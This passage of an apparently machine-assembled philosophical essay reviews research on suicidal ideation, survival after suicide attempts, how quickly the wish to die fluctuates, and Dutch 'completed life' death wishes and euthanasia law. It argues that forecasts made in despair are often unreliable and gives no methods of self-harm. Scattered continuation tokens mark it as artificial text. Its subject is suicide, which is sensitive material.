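Depression can also lead people to judge that life is pointless. A man who no longer enjoys his allotment may conclude that growing vegetables was never worth doing, when only his ability to enjoy it has changed. *The Association Between Negative Emotion and Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Migrant Workers* summarises earlier research on how negative emotions add to hopelessness and weaken people's sense of purpose and worth. If depression causes both the judgement and suicidal thoughts, the two will occur together even when the judgement is false.

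Depression is probably not the whole explanation, since the result for students held after the researchers controlled for it. Costanza and colleagues report that people's sense of meaning is fairly stable, so we can't dismiss every judgement that life is pointless as a passing mood. But a stable belief can still be wrong, as when a shy man believes for years that nobody likes him. It can also change, and the review cites evidence that therapy aimed at meaning reduces the risk of suicide.

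In some of the reviewed studies, a sense of meaning seemed to protect people from suicidal thoughts but religiosity did not. This fits Mathews's interviews about what makes life seem worth living.

### After a suicide attempt

Survivors of suicide attempts provide a more direct test of such forecasts, because many had concluded that their lives were not worth continuing and then lived to see what came next. Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022) pooled 41 studies in *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*. They estimated that 2.8 per cent of survivors die by suicide within a year, 5.6 per cent within five years and 7.4 per cent within ten, so more than nine in ten do not die by suicide in the decade after an attempt.

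Longer studies give similar results. Suominen, Isometsä and colleagues (2004) followed 224 Finnish patients for 12 years, and 8 per cent died by suicide. Probert-Lindström, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term risk factors for suicide in suicide attempters*, followed 1,044 Swedish patients for between 21 and 32 years, and 7.2 per cent died by suicide. The figure is higher in *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, where 13 of 98 people had died by suicide after 37 years. About another 30 per cent of the Swedish patients had died of other causes.

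The figures are lower when researchers include people who harmed themselves without meaning to die. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, estimated that 3.9 per cent of people who went to hospital after self-harm died by suicide within five years.

These years are still dangerous, and Carroll and colleagues note that the suicide rate after self-harm can be up to 100 times that of the general population. *Risk of suicide attempt repetition after an index attempt* (López Sola, Mediavilla and colleagues, 2023) found that about 20 per cent of survivors made another attempt. In the Swedish study *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder*, survivors with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression had between 2.5 and 4.1 times the comparison group's risk of suicide. Many of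 the later suicides happened within the first year, which is a strong reason to give people treatment and company during that time.

People who survive a suicide attempt are not always glad to be alive. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Brown and colleagues, 2005) reports how 393 patients felt about having survived. Researchers had approached them within a day or two of their admission to hospital. Of these patients, 36 per cent regretted the attempt and were glad to be alive, 43 per cent were ambivalent, and 22 per cent wished they had died.

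Even within days of the attempt, only about a fifth clearly wished they had died. They were more likely to die by suicide later (8 of 85, compared with 12 of the other 308), but the researchers found no suicide among the remaining 77 over the five to ten years of the study. If someone wishes she had died just after an attempt, others therefore have good reason to look after her, but her wish doesn't reliably show whether she will always feel that way.

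*Suicidal Career in Severe Depression among Long-Term Survivors* (Crona, Mossberg and Brådvik, 2013) reports interviews with 75 former patients with severe depression, held between 37 and 53 years after they had entered hospital. Twenty-nine of them had attempted suicide, usually early in their illness. They spent more time depressed after their attempts than before, so if they had expected more depression, they were right. But the attempts stopped, sometimes decades before the last episode of depression, and the researchers suggest that suicidal feelings can heal while the illness continues. The study could include only people who were still alive, so it may give too hopeful an impression.

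All these studies leave out people who died at their first attempt. Their futures might have been worse on average than the survivors', or much the same, and nobody can check their predictions. The evidence from survivors can't show that every bleak forecast is false, but it does suggest that wanting to die, even strongly enough to act on it, is usually not a settled attitude.

### How long the wish to die lasts

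Researchers once relied on people's memories of their suicidal thoughts over weeks or months, but can now ask them several times a day on their phones. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, did this with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the rating a few hours earlier by at least one standard deviation, which is a large change. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, also concludes that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time.

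How long suicidal thoughts seem to last depends on how often researchers ask about them. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts answered frequent questions over 42 days, rating their desire and intent from 0 to 10. The study, *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), estimated that severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when researchers asked less often, but only 1.4 hours when they asked more often. If they ask only in the morning and evening, two bad hours separated by a calm afternoon can look like one bad day. Strong intent passed even more quickly than strong desire.

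Short episodes can recur, and someone who wants to die for an hour every day is suffering badly. A wish that comes and goes isn't necessarily mistaken either. But suppose a woman thinks at two o'clock that her future holds nothing for her, and at four o'clock that it might be all right. If she has learned nothing new about her future in between, as is probably the case, at least one of her judgements must reflect something other than the evidence, such as her mood, how tired she is or whether somebody telephoned.

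Many suicidal people also want both to live and to die. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* cites a survey in which 94 per cent of suicidal people had at some time debated inwardly whether to live or die. *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters* reports that the psychologists Kovacs and Beck similarly saw suicidal behaviour as one possible result of a struggle between the two wishes. This makes it harder to judge from a person's present desires whether she has anything to live for. A woman who can't bear her pain but wants to be there for her daughter has a desire of the kind Williams thought could keep someone going, even on a day when her wish to die is stronger.

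### Hopelessness and predicting one's own feelings

Hopelessness, as psychologists use the word, is a general expectation that the future will be bad. It has predicted suicide in some studies but not in others. Henriques and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was one of the best predictors among hospital patients with suicidal thoughts. But it did not predict later suicide among the suicide attempt survivors in their own sample, perhaps because researchers measured it after the attempt, when people's feelings were in turmoil. Suominen and colleagues found that the strength of a patient's intent to die predicted later suicide, but hopelessness did not significantly predict it. Kleiman and Nock add that hopelessness can predict how suicidal thoughts change over months or years but not over hours or days.

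Even if hopelessness predicted suicide perfectly, this would show only that people who expect the worst are more likely to die by suicide, not that they forecast their futures accurately. To test their forecasts, we would need to know how their lives would have gone, which we cannot observe once they have died.

Studies of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, come closer to such a test. Coppersmith and Jaroszewski (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, note that people often get these predictions wrong, and that people with certain psychiatric conditions are even less accurate about some future states. The healthy people in the dialysis study were not in despair, yet they misjudged how they would feel as patients. A depressed person has the same difficulty, and she must also imagine feeling well while she cannot feel that way.

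People in despair may sincerely predict that they won't improve, but their prediction may be little evidence of whether they will. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are in a similar crisis, that 80 of them will feel much better in a year, and that despair leads 90 per cent of them to predict no improvement, whatever their real prospects. Then 72 of the 80 who will improve make this prediction, and so do 18 of the 20 who won't. So 72 of the 90 people who predict no improvement, or 80 per cent, will in fact improve. This is the same proportion as in the whole group, so the prediction gives no evidence either way.

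Real forecasts are probably better than this, because people know things about their own lives. But a gloomy prediction is evidence only to the extent that people make it more often when it is true than when it is false. If depression makes nearly everyone who has it gloomy, how similar illnesses and griefs went for other people may be a better guide to a depressed person's future than that person's own certainty.

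People in despair can still be right about some things. A man may be right that his business has failed and that he will be in debt for years, but despair is most likely to distort his prediction that he will care about nothing else during those years.

### Older people who feel their life is complete

The doubts raised so far about people in a crisis apply less easily to an older person who is not seriously ill, has thought about her life calmly, and has wanted to die for years. This situation is known in Dutch public debate as a "completed life". In *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, Hartog, Zomers and colleagues (2020) used a survey completed by 21,294 Dutch people aged 55 or over to estimate how many people are in this position.

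The researchers first asked people whether they saw no future for themselves and longed for death while not being severely ill. They then excluded anyone whose answers suggested severe illness or severe depression, or whose wish had lasted less than a year. This left 267 people, or 1.25 per cent of everyone who took part. Of these, 155 had seriously considered suicide in the past year or taken some step connected with their wish, even one as small as recording what medical treatment they would refuse. But most of the 155 wanted a natural death. Only 36 people, or 0.17 per cent of participants, wanted to end their lives, with or without help.

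The wish often seemed long-lasting. Of the 267, 63 per cent said they had had it for a few years and 19 per cent for their whole lives. These figures rely on memory, which the researchers warn may depend on people's current mood. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show how many will still have the wish in five years. Another Dutch study, cited in *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness*, found that 4 per cent of people aged 57 to 99 currently had a wish to die or a weakened wish to live, while 12 per cent had experienced thoughts of death or a wish to die at some time. The questions differed slightly, but the gap suggests that many such wishes pass.

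These wishes to die are also less definite than the phrase "completed life" implies. Of the 267 people, 49 per cent said they found life worthwhile at that moment. *Current wishes to die* cites interviews in which older people with a strong wish to die also gave reasons to live, such as being part of their grandchildren's lives. In *I live my own life*, a study of nursing-home residents with an average age of 88, 11 of 117 people had moderate or high scores for both the will to live and the wish to die.

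The group also does not match the usual picture of healthy people over 75 looking back on a finished life, since four-fifths were under 75. Hartog and colleagues compared them with people who had answered no to the opening question, using a smaller sample of those people for some measures.

| | Persistent wish to die | Answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Lived alone | 52% | 25% |
| Had no children | 27% | 16% |
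| Lower social class | 53% | 40% |
| Had at least one listed illness | 91% | 72% |
| Typical depression score (0–21) | 10 | 3 |

Participants could therefore still be depressed even though severe depression had been excluded, and a score of 10 suggests mild depression. *Current wishes to die* lists loneliness and a small social network among the factors associated with such wishes, though people who live alone are not necessarily lonely. The evidence about money worries is less direct, because the survey's measure of social class combined education with the main earner's occupation and left out income and debt.

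The researchers draw no conclusion about whether ill health causes the wish to die. The same caution applies to isolation, since wanting to die may also lead someone to withdraw from other people. But if loneliness is part of the cause, someone who says "my life is complete" may mean that life is not worth continuing if it stays this lonely. The widower who took up choral singing at seventy might have said at sixty-nine that his life was complete.

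The hard case remains. A woman of 82 who expected four years ago that her days would be empty, and has found them so despite good company and treatment, has better evidence about her future than someone in the first month of grief, because her expectation has so far proved correct. There seem to be few people like her, and her experience is not evidence about anyone else's life. Her conclusion also depends on the disputed premise that an empty future can count in favour of death at all.

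Dutch law does not accept a completed life as sufficient grounds for euthanasia. Doctors may agree to a request only if they are convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably, and the suffering must come mainly from a medical condition. In 2016 a government committee advised against changing the law. Hartog and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 per cent of Dutch people favoured letting the very old obtain a doctor's help to die, but only 38 per cent did when the question described a particular 86-year-old who was not severely ill.

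Drimble's *Groep burgers wil euthanasie op agenda Tweede Kamer zetten* (2026) reported in June on a Dutch citizens' initiative that would let everyone aged 18 or over decide about euthanasia for themselves. In September, according to Omroep Brabant's *Euthanasie-initiatief van Wim van Dijk (81) komt in de Tweede Kamer* (2026), the lower house declared Van Dijk's initiative for looser rules admissible, which brings it before parliament but changes no law. Three days later, the cabinet sent parliament a letter about giving the public better information, *Verbetering van de voorlichting over het levenseinde en euthanasie* (2026). It describes the existing law, which exempts doctors from punishment if they follow its requirements of due care.

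This dispute is partly about who should judge a person's future. Evidence about forecasts can help answer that question but can't settle it, because people also disagree about autonomy and what the state should permit.

### Which forecasts are better founded

A person's forecast of her future deserves least trust when she makes it in an acute crisis and it concerns how she will feel for years. It deserves more when it covers a short period, concerns a condition whose course doctors understand, and stays the same on her better days. The clearest examples come from people who are dying. *Wishes to die at the end of life*, an interview study of patients with cancer, organ failure, neurological disease or frailty, found that those who thought death was near had more realistic and concrete wishes than those who thought it was far off.

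A patient's wish to die can change, sometimes close to death. *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die* reports that the wish may disappear when a patient's situation improves and return when it worsens. One patient had told his wife that life was not worth continuing if his severe, constant pain did not go away. This left open what he would want if his doctors could relieve the pain. Patients who know exactly how bad their illness feels may still not know what palliative care can do for them.

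These doubts matter a great deal on the deprivation account, because a mistake about the good years ahead can reverse its conclusion. They matter equally to Cholbi's claim about having nothing to live for, since a person who sees nothing ahead may only be describing her mood. But they matter little to the simplest version of the view that only suffering counts, because a more accurate forecast of happiness would not change its conclusion.

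Forecasts can also be too hopeful. A man who expects to recover from an illness may not, and will then suffer more than he expected. But he can still look for other treatment or help, whereas death cannot be undone. This is a reason to wait, especially when a bleak forecast depends heavily on mood, which may soon change. If severe suicidal desire lasts an hour or two on average, it will often have eased by the evening, though the grief or debt behind it may take much longer to deal with.
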